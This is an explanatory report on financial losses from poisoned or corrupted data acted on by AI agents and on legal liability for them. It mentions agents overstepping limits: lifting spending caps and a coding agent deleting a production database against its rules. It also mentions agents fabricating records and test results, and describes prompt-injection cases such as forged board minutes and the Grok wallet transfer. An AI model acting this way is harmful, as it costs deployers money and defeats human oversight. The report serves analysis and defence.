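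The company can't do much about p, but it can reduce n cheaply. If a clerk compares the supplier's own statement with the company's payments every four weeks, n falls to about four and the expected loss falls to $504. A $5,000 limit on total payments to a new account would stop the third weekly payment. The limit wouldn't stop any payments if the supplier billed $2,100 once a month, because the account would no longer count as new by the second invoice.

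The agent also must not be able to change the spending limit. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Unity's $110 million

The best-documented large loss from bad data happened at Unity Software and didn't involve an AI agent. Unity makes tools for building video games and sells advertising inside the games, using models that predict which players will respond to which advert. In May 2022 it told investors that problems in its advertising business would cost it about $110 million that year.

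Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) attribute the $110 million to two problems. A fault in Unity's platform made its advert-targeting tool less accurate. Separately, Unity lost the value of some of its training data, "due, in part," to bad data from a large customer. Unity didn't divide the sum between the two problems, so the share caused by bad data is unknown, although people often attribute all of it to bad data.

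The sum is also an estimate of missing revenue rather than money that left Unity's accounts. Unity expected about $66 million of the shortfall in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth. It cut its forecast for the year's revenue growth from as much as 36% to between 22% and 28%. Unity (2022) reported second-quarter revenue of $297.0 million, slightly above the lowered forecast of $290–295 million. So the slowdown was real, but nobody can know what Unity would have earned without the faults.

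Much of the cost came after Unity had found the problem. It had to rebuild the data, retrain the models and then wait for advertisers to increase their spending again. Engineers making repairs also couldn't finish new products that Unity had expected to bring in revenue. The formula for the invoice agent leaves out these costs, but when training data is corrupted, they may be larger than the damage done before anyone notices. By contrast, a clerk can fix a false supplier record in a minute, but then has to check the notes the agent has written since.

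### The vending machine

In late 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The reporter Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, gives a different order of events from the usual story, in which journalists showed the agent forged documents and it gave everything away.

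The first version of Claudius lost money even though nobody gave it forged documents. After more than 140 messages from one journalist, it announced a day when everything was free. Another journalist then cited a made-up company rule against charging for goods, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

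In the second round, Anthropic installed a better model and added a second agent, the "CEO", to supervise Claudius. A journalist forged a PDF stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. In the minutes, the board suspended the CEO's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the CEO, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again. Stern gives no separate figure for this round.

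The second round is the better example of deliberate poisoning and a bad sign for companies that rely on one agent to supervise another. The CEO agent had no independent way to check who sat on the board, so it relied on the same forged papers as Claudius. But the sum was tiny, the journalists had been invited to cause trouble, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than its commercial ones.

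### Instagram's support agent

In March 2026, Meta gave its AI support assistant the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media. Hackers then used the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. They asked for help with someone else's account and gave their own email address, and the system sent a password-reset link to that address.

Many reports describe the attack as hackers tricking a chatbot, but in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the AI tool "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the email address with the one on file. Meta has an interest in defending its tool, but its explanation fits the attack well, because if the check had worked, it wouldn't have mattered what the hackers told the assistant.

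The false email address is a very simple kind of corrupted data. The attack was damaging because it worked so many times. Gizmodo reports that it began on April 17 and that Meta discovered it 44 days later, on May 31. Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225, or about 460 a day. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be smaller. Meta counted everyone who had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication and had probably lost the account to a hacker, but some of these people may have logged in themselves.

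Meta's letter doesn't estimate the financial losses. An estimate would require valuing the stolen Instagram accounts, and an account might be worth nothing to a person who rarely uses it but a great deal to a shop that takes all its orders there.

### Agents that gave away cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency makes losses easy to see because the transfers are public, but it makes them hard to value.

On May 4, 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to take about 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker posted a Morse code message on X, and Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency payments, together treated it as an order to transfer the tokens.

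The attacker had prepared the wallet first. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the wallet held a digital membership pass that expanded what it could transfer. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* says the attacker gave it the pass, and that 80% of the money came back after people identified and contacted the attacker. If the tokens were worth $175,000, the final loss was about $35,000, though most headlines used the larger number.

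The gap between the reported loss and the actual loss is even wider in the case of Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by an OpenAI employee. In February 2026, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of a joke currency named after the agent. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives the value as $441,000. But few people were buying the currency, so neither the agent nor the stranger could have sold the holding for that much. The price fell as the stranger sold, and COIN360 reports that the sale raised only about $50,000.

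It isn't clear that anyone deceived this agent. Even if the story about the uncle's tetanus was false, it would explain only a gift of 4 SOL, and the agent gave away everything. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* links the mistake to a reset of the agent's session. If the agent had lost track of what it owned, incomplete data caused the mistake. Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt.

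Automated traders acted on planted news long before AI agents existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many observers blamed the drop on programs that trade on headlines. The brief fall in the market's total value greatly overstates the harm, because investors who kept their shares lost nothing and those who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers.

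### Damage to reputation

Damage to a company's reputation costs it money when customers, suppliers or investors treat it differently as a result. An embarrassing article about the unpaid invoices costs nothing unless someone acts on it. If the bracket supplier, unpaid for 13 weeks, stopped giving the company its 5% discount on large orders, the company would lose $105 an order, or $5,460 over a year of weekly orders.

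By that standard, there is plenty of evidence of bad press but very little of damage. The clearest measured effect is that companies withdraw products. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory system after nine months of miscounts. Meta switched off its support tool on the day it discovered the attack, but planned to bring it back after fixing the email check. Even these decisions are better evidence of whether the products worked than of what customers thought of the companies.

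News coverage can also attribute more harm to an incident than it caused. Reports on the Instagram attacks featured the hacked Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that hackers used the support tool to hack it, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. There seem to be no figures on whether anyone left Instagram as a result. Lobstar Wilde's mistake may have helped its owner, because the publicity brought in traders and the price of its currency rose.

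Share prices seem to be a better measure, and the standard method is to compare the company's fall with its competitors'. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 4% of its value on the day it announces an incident, while its competitors lose 1%. The extra 3% is $300 million. If the incident itself cost $50 million, investors expect another $250 million of harm from other sources, such as lost customers and fines.

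The method only works when the company announces nothing else that day. Unity's shares fell sharply after its announcement in May 2022, but Unity had also published its quarterly results and cut its forecast at the same time, which gave investors good reason to sell even if they thought no worse of its engineers. Zillow's share price is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the company announced its losses on houses together with the closure of its home-buying business.

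Surveys about reputation mostly record the harm people expect rather than harm that has been measured. In one that AAP reported, business leaders named reputational damage, fines, lost revenue and disrupted supply chains as the four areas most vulnerable to incidents involving agents.

### What the surveys count

Companies that sell security or management software for AI agents often publish surveys of how many businesses have had trouble with them. The results differ widely:

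| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| EMA and Cequence | Agents acted outside their intended scope | 65% |
| EMA and Cequence | This had a measurable effect on the organisation | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Agents exceeded their permissions | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
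| Dataiku, UK | An agent broke company policy and affected the business or its customers | 53% |
| Dataiku, all eight countries | The same | 31% |

*88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports the ServiceNow figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) and DSG report the figures from EMA's survey of 202 technology and security leaders. The Cloud Security Alliance figures come from the Alliance itself. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reports the Dataiku figures.

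Much of the variation comes from what each question covered. In EMA's survey, the share fell from 65% to 29% when the question was about measurable effects rather than any out-of-scope action. None of these questions mentions data. Deleting the wrong file because of a vague request counts, but an agent that pays a forged invoice may not be counted, since it stayed within its permissions and broke no policy.

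The surveys also count companies rather than agents. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a year. A company with 1,000 independent agents then has a 1 − 0.999^1000 chance of at least one incident, or about 63%. In a survey of such companies, about 63% would report an incident, even though only about one agent in a thousand had caused one.

Dataiku's UK result may also rest on a small sample. The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries, but the published coverage doesn't give the number in Britain. According to IT Brief UK, an earlier round of 600 included only 75 British CIOs, all from large organisations. If the UK sample was about that size again, the 53% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 53% and 31%, but British CIOs might know more about their agents'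 failures or be more willing to admit them.

Two of Dataiku's other UK figures are more useful for estimating losses. Of the officers surveyed, 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious AI, a delay that directly affects n. Only 49% could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done. The rest would struggle to tell whether a loss began with bad data, a bad model or a bad instruction.

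### What Cyera's 188 cases are

Counts of real incidents avoid some of these problems. Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera, a data-security company, published the best-known count, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, in May 2026. They started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers then reviewed its work by hand. They identified 344 cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of them an agent had caused harm without any outside attacker.

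The definition excludes deliberate poisoning by outsiders, so the 188 cases can't measure it. They could include accidental defects in data, but Cyera sorted cases by what happened, such as deleted files or exposed secrets, and has no category for bad data as a cause. The 23 cases in the group "silent integrity failure" mostly involve agents that created false records or fake test results, so the bad data was the harm rather than its cause.

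Cyera's numbers also don't quite match. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Cyera doesn't explain the difference.

Only 19 cases involved financial harm, and most of Cyera's examples are agents that ran up bills while stuck in a loop, like the accounting agent with its null value. Three of them cost $47,000 each. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, or the three cases could be versions of one story that spread through different forums. If they are the same story, at least two of the 19 cases are duplicates.

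Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December. It attributes the rise to companies adopting coding agents, which is plausible. But people also started paying more attention to such failures, and a count of public reports can't separate the two effects. Cyera thinks many incidents never become public, and it's probably right, although it sells products to prevent them.

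### Why the total is unknown

The 2026 edition of IBM's annual study of data breaches found that attacks in which criminals used AI, for example to write convincing emails, added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. The study is sometimes cited because figures on losses from data poisoning are lacking, but these attacks don't require poisoned data, and the victims may not have any agents.

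A usable estimate would need every loss sorted by cause, and companies don't keep their records that way. A company would record the 13 payments to the fraudster's account as payment fraud, whether a clerk or an agent had made them. It wouldn't record the missing discount of $105 on each order, because nobody would notice it. A total for data poisoning would therefore leave out both losses.

Adding up the known cases wouldn't help either, because most of the total would be Unity's missing revenue, and Unity's case involved no agent.

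Researchers could better estimate how often corrupted data leads to a wrong payment, and how much it costs, by taking a random sample of payments that agents had made. They would check each payment against the original contract and bank details, and trace every wrong one back through the agent's data. The sample would have to be very large to include rare frauds, and companies would have to share their financial records.

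Until someone does this, p is close to a guess. If the chance of a forged bank account reaching the agent is 10% a year, the company's expected loss from the saved supplier record is $1,638. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is about $16, which is less than the cost of paying a clerk to check supplier statements for an hour a month.

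## Legal liability and regulation

Whether the company can make someone else pay for the $27,300 its agent sent to a fraudster depends on who is legally liable for an agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls that question "wide open", at least for harm to consumers.

Some of the law on AI agents is settled. An agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect money from it. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. If a wrong stock record leads the purchasing agent to order 5,000 brackets instead of 500, the company will probably have to honour the order, unless the supplier had reason to know it was a mistake. The law is less clear when an agent harms someone by telling them something false.

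### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision concerns a bereavement fare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

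Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result.

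Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Many accounts wrongly attribute that description of the chatbot to the airline. He wrote that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.

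Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The damages should have been C$670.88. The decision contains two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.)

Nobody established where the wrong answer came from, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The cause could have been an old policy in its data, a badly written script or an answer made up by a language model. The chatbot may well have been a scripted program, since Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although people often cite the case as an AI hallucination.

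For anyone harmed by corrupted data, the most important part of the decision is that Moffatt won without identifying the faulty record. The invoice agent told the unpaid supplier that the invoice was paid. If the supplier lost money by relying on that message, it could bring a similar claim without finding the forged email.

The decision has limited weight, since other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. In a lawyer's commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) sees the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right because Rivers didn't need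 a new rule for AI.

### The FTC on "rogue" agents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken a similar position on agents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026 that he would resist "anthropomorphizing" them. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), a reposted article, quotes his remarks at length. Ferguson said that when companies announce that an agent broke loose, the audit trails show that it had instructions to do what it did. He compared agents to a hammer and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

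Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision supports these remarks, and that Ferguson has taken a narrower view of developers' liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law.

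The hammer comparison also fits poisoned data badly, because two parties directed the invoice agent. The company told it to pay suppliers, and the fraudster told it where to send the money. Brinsa offers a more useful test, which separates the developer who builds the agent, the deployer who gives it access to data and tools, and the user who makes the request. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke the company's written safety rules and deleted its production database in about nine seconds. It was able to do this because it found a working credential in an unrelated file. By the same reasoning, whoever let the invoice agent pay new accounts without approval allowed the fraudster's instruction to work.

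An investigator needs records to apply any such test. Zweifel-Keegan's column for privacy professionals, *A view from DC*, argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto standard, under which companies would need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

### Getting the money back

A consumer whose agent makes a bad payment may be able to recover the money from a bank, but Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the legal protections "murky". US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers when someone without authority moves their money. But if a consumer gives another person access to an account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. The rules were written for people, and it isn't clear how they apply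 to an agent that misused access its owner granted.

If a shopping agent pays a fake shop by credit card, its owner can dispute the charge because the goods never arrived, regardless of who placed the order. But if the agent orders a product because of an outdated review and a real shop delivers it as ordered, the owner may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

The invoice company has fewer rights, because these rules protect consumers. Under the commercial code that governs most business transfers in the United States, a bank that receives a payment may generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the name doesn't match. The fraudster's bank can therefore credit money meant for the bracket supplier to someone else's account without owing the company anything.

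### Rules about the data itself

Three laws set standards for data directly:

| Law | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | High-risk systems need sound training data and protection against errors and poisoning | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
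| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Agencies that report on people must use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" | For wilful violations, up to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, plus punitive damages, with no overall cap |

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from, examine it for bias and identify gaps. The article contains little about outdated data and mentions updating only as one step in preparing data.

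Article 15 requires the finished system to withstand errors and inconsistencies as well as attacks, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. If a system keeps learning, its developers must also reduce feedback loops.

A forged price list in a contract store isn't training data, so Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover it, though Article 15 probably does. Article 26 requires deployers to make sure the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

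But these articles apply only to high-risk systems. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists hiring, credit and education among the high-risk uses. Paying suppliers isn't one of them, so neither article applies to the invoice agent, though both would apply to an agent that screened the same company's job applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The deadline for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by its deadline generally doesn't have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly, so a hiring agent released in November 2027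 could remain in use for years without meeting them.

The same regulation changed several rules on data:

- Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, won't do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Other developers and deployers get similar permission but no duty to look for bias.
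- A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too.
- Breaking the rules on written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and services can now lead to a fine.
- For companies just above the EU's size limit for small businesses, the maximum fine is now the lower of the two amounts. With a turnover of €100 million, that means €3 million instead of €15 million.

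The GDPR applies to many more systems but only to personal data. It covers a self-employed welder's bank details, for example, but not a steel company's. The welder can demand that a company that holds data about them correct what is inaccurate and complete what is incomplete, including any notes in the long-term memory of the company's agent.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that lenders, employers and landlords buy about people. To limit outdated data, it requires most negative information to come off a report after seven years. Reporting agencies usually have 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, and a lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell them. A single error isn't automatically a violation, because the law only requires reasonable procedures for keeping reports accurate.

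Damages for inaccurate data can be large. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a jury awarded 8,185 of them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered a harm that let them sue over the false alerts. By the same reasoning, a person probably could not sue over a false note in an agent's memory that never affected a task.

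### Enforcement so far

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved bad data in a facial-recognition system, not a language-model agent. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Many of the reference images were blurry pictures from security cameras and employees' phones, and the company didn't test the system's accuracy before using it. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person's image, in over 130 stores. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

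Rite Aid disputed the FTC's allegations but settled in December 2023 without paying a fine. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Losing a model could hurt a company that depends on it more than a fine would. The FTC took action against Rite Aid and not the firms that supplied the software, although one supplier had disclaimed any promise of accuracy in its contract.

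Settlements over lending and tenant screening involve more familiar data faults:

| Company | Amount | Fault alleged |
|---|---|---|
| TransUnion's tenant-screening business, 2023 | $15 million | Reports included sealed eviction records and listed some cases twice or with the wrong outcome |
| SafeRent, 2024 | About $2.3 million | A tenant score used credit history but left out housing vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent |
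| Earnest, 2025 | $2.5 million | A student-loan model used the average default rate at an applicant's college |

TransUnion was accused of reporting records that were inaccurate or should have been left out, and SafeRent of producing an incomplete score. Earnest's default rates may have been accurate, but Massachusetts alleged that they served as a proxy that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. All three cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

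In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company rather than the employers that used its software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the screening tools learned from biased data.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But the first matters well beyond hiring, because a developer whose software makes a customer's decisions may have to answer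 for them directly. (iTutorGroup's settlement, by contrast, concerned an employer that had allegedly programmed the age limits itself.)

### When a third party poisons the data

None of these cases involved an attacker. When an attacker plants the false data, the injured party can seek compensation from any of the deployer, the developer, the data supplier and the attacker.

The deployer usually pays first. A company whose agent sends $27,300 to a stranger still owes its supplier, and courts dealt with forged bank details long before companies used agents. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer sent about $570,000 to a fraudster after receiving new payment instructions by email. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, which had been better placed to discover the fraud and could have phoned the seller. The seller can share the blame if the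 fraudster broke into its email account. In 2018, a federal appeals court sent a similar dispute between two car dealers back to the lower court to decide whose carelessness had contributed more.

An agent that pays without calling anyone is much like that buyer. Blaming a criminal is also a weak defense once the crime is foreseeable, and published research on poisoned memories and documents makes such attacks hard to call unforeseeable.

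The developer may be liable if the agent had a fault that reasonable care would have prevented. One traditional test, from a 1947 opinion by the US judge Learned Hand, treats a precaution as necessary when

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a developer sells the invoice agent to 1,000 companies, each with an expected loss of $1,638 a year from forged bank details, and a confirmation step that prevents these losses would cost $200,000 a year. The expected losses come to about $1.6 million, so leaving out the step is careless. But that relies on the guess of a 10% yearly chance of a forgery. At 0.1%, the expected losses are about $16,000 and the developer has done nothing wrong.

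Even a careless developer may owe the company very little. Software contracts often cap damages at the fees paid, and many US states don't let one party to a contract sue the other for negligence over purely financial losses. Individuals in the EU will be better protected under a new product-liability directive, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026. If a defective product injures someone or damages private property, its manufacturer is just as liable when a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. But businesses can't use the directive to recover misdirected payments.

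A data supplier is easiest to hold liable if it promised accuracy in a contract. If the company pays for a feed of steel prices and an attacker alters the feed, the company can sue for breach of that promise. Without such a promise, the company would have to show that the supplier owed it a duty of care, as Moffatt did. Someone who publishes a free web page rarely owes such a duty to each reader. The AI Act's rules on supplier agreements similarly exempt tools and components, other than general-purpose models, released under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds on a free set of poisoned traces may be able to sue only the attacker.

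In principle, the attacker is liable for all the harm. Forging an invoice is fraud whether a clerk or an agent reads it, and a court can order the fraudster to repay the money. But to recover it, the company has to find the fraudster, who is often abroad, before the money is gone.

How hacking laws apply is less certain. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified to the US Senate that the main US hacking statute covers only intentional access to a computer. If a planted instruction makes the invoice agent break into a supplier's system, the statute may not apply to the company, because nobody there intended the break-in. The attacker did intend it but never connected to the supplier's computer, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the agent was the attacker's tool.

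### Whether the deployer should pay

The first reason to hold deployers liable is that they control the agent, deciding which emails it reads, which accounts it can pay and when a person must approve a payment. They also profit from it and can insure against its mistakes, while a customer or job applicant has no way to inspect it. Employers are already liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, even when a fraudster has fooled the employee. If a company could avoid this liability by replacing a clerk with an agent, it would have a reason to do so even when the clerk was more careful.

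The main objection to making only deployers liable is that they can't prevent harm from faults they can't detect, such as a backdoor in a rented model. The developer could fix such a fault once for all its customers, but it has less reason to if only deployers pay, especially when its contracts cap what it owes. Small companies would suffer most, since they can neither negotiate better contracts nor hire experts to test a model.

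If a deployer couldn't have found a fault, that is a good argument for letting it recover from the developer, but a weaker one for letting it refuse to compensate the injured person. A supplier or job applicant usually knows only the company they dealt with, and would struggle to prove whether the fault lay in an email, the agent's memory or the model's weights. It makes more sense for the deployer to compensate them and then claim from the developer the share of the loss caused by faults the deployer couldn't have found. That requires logs detailed enough to show the cause, and contracts that don't cap the developer's share at a small sum, such as one month's subscription fee.
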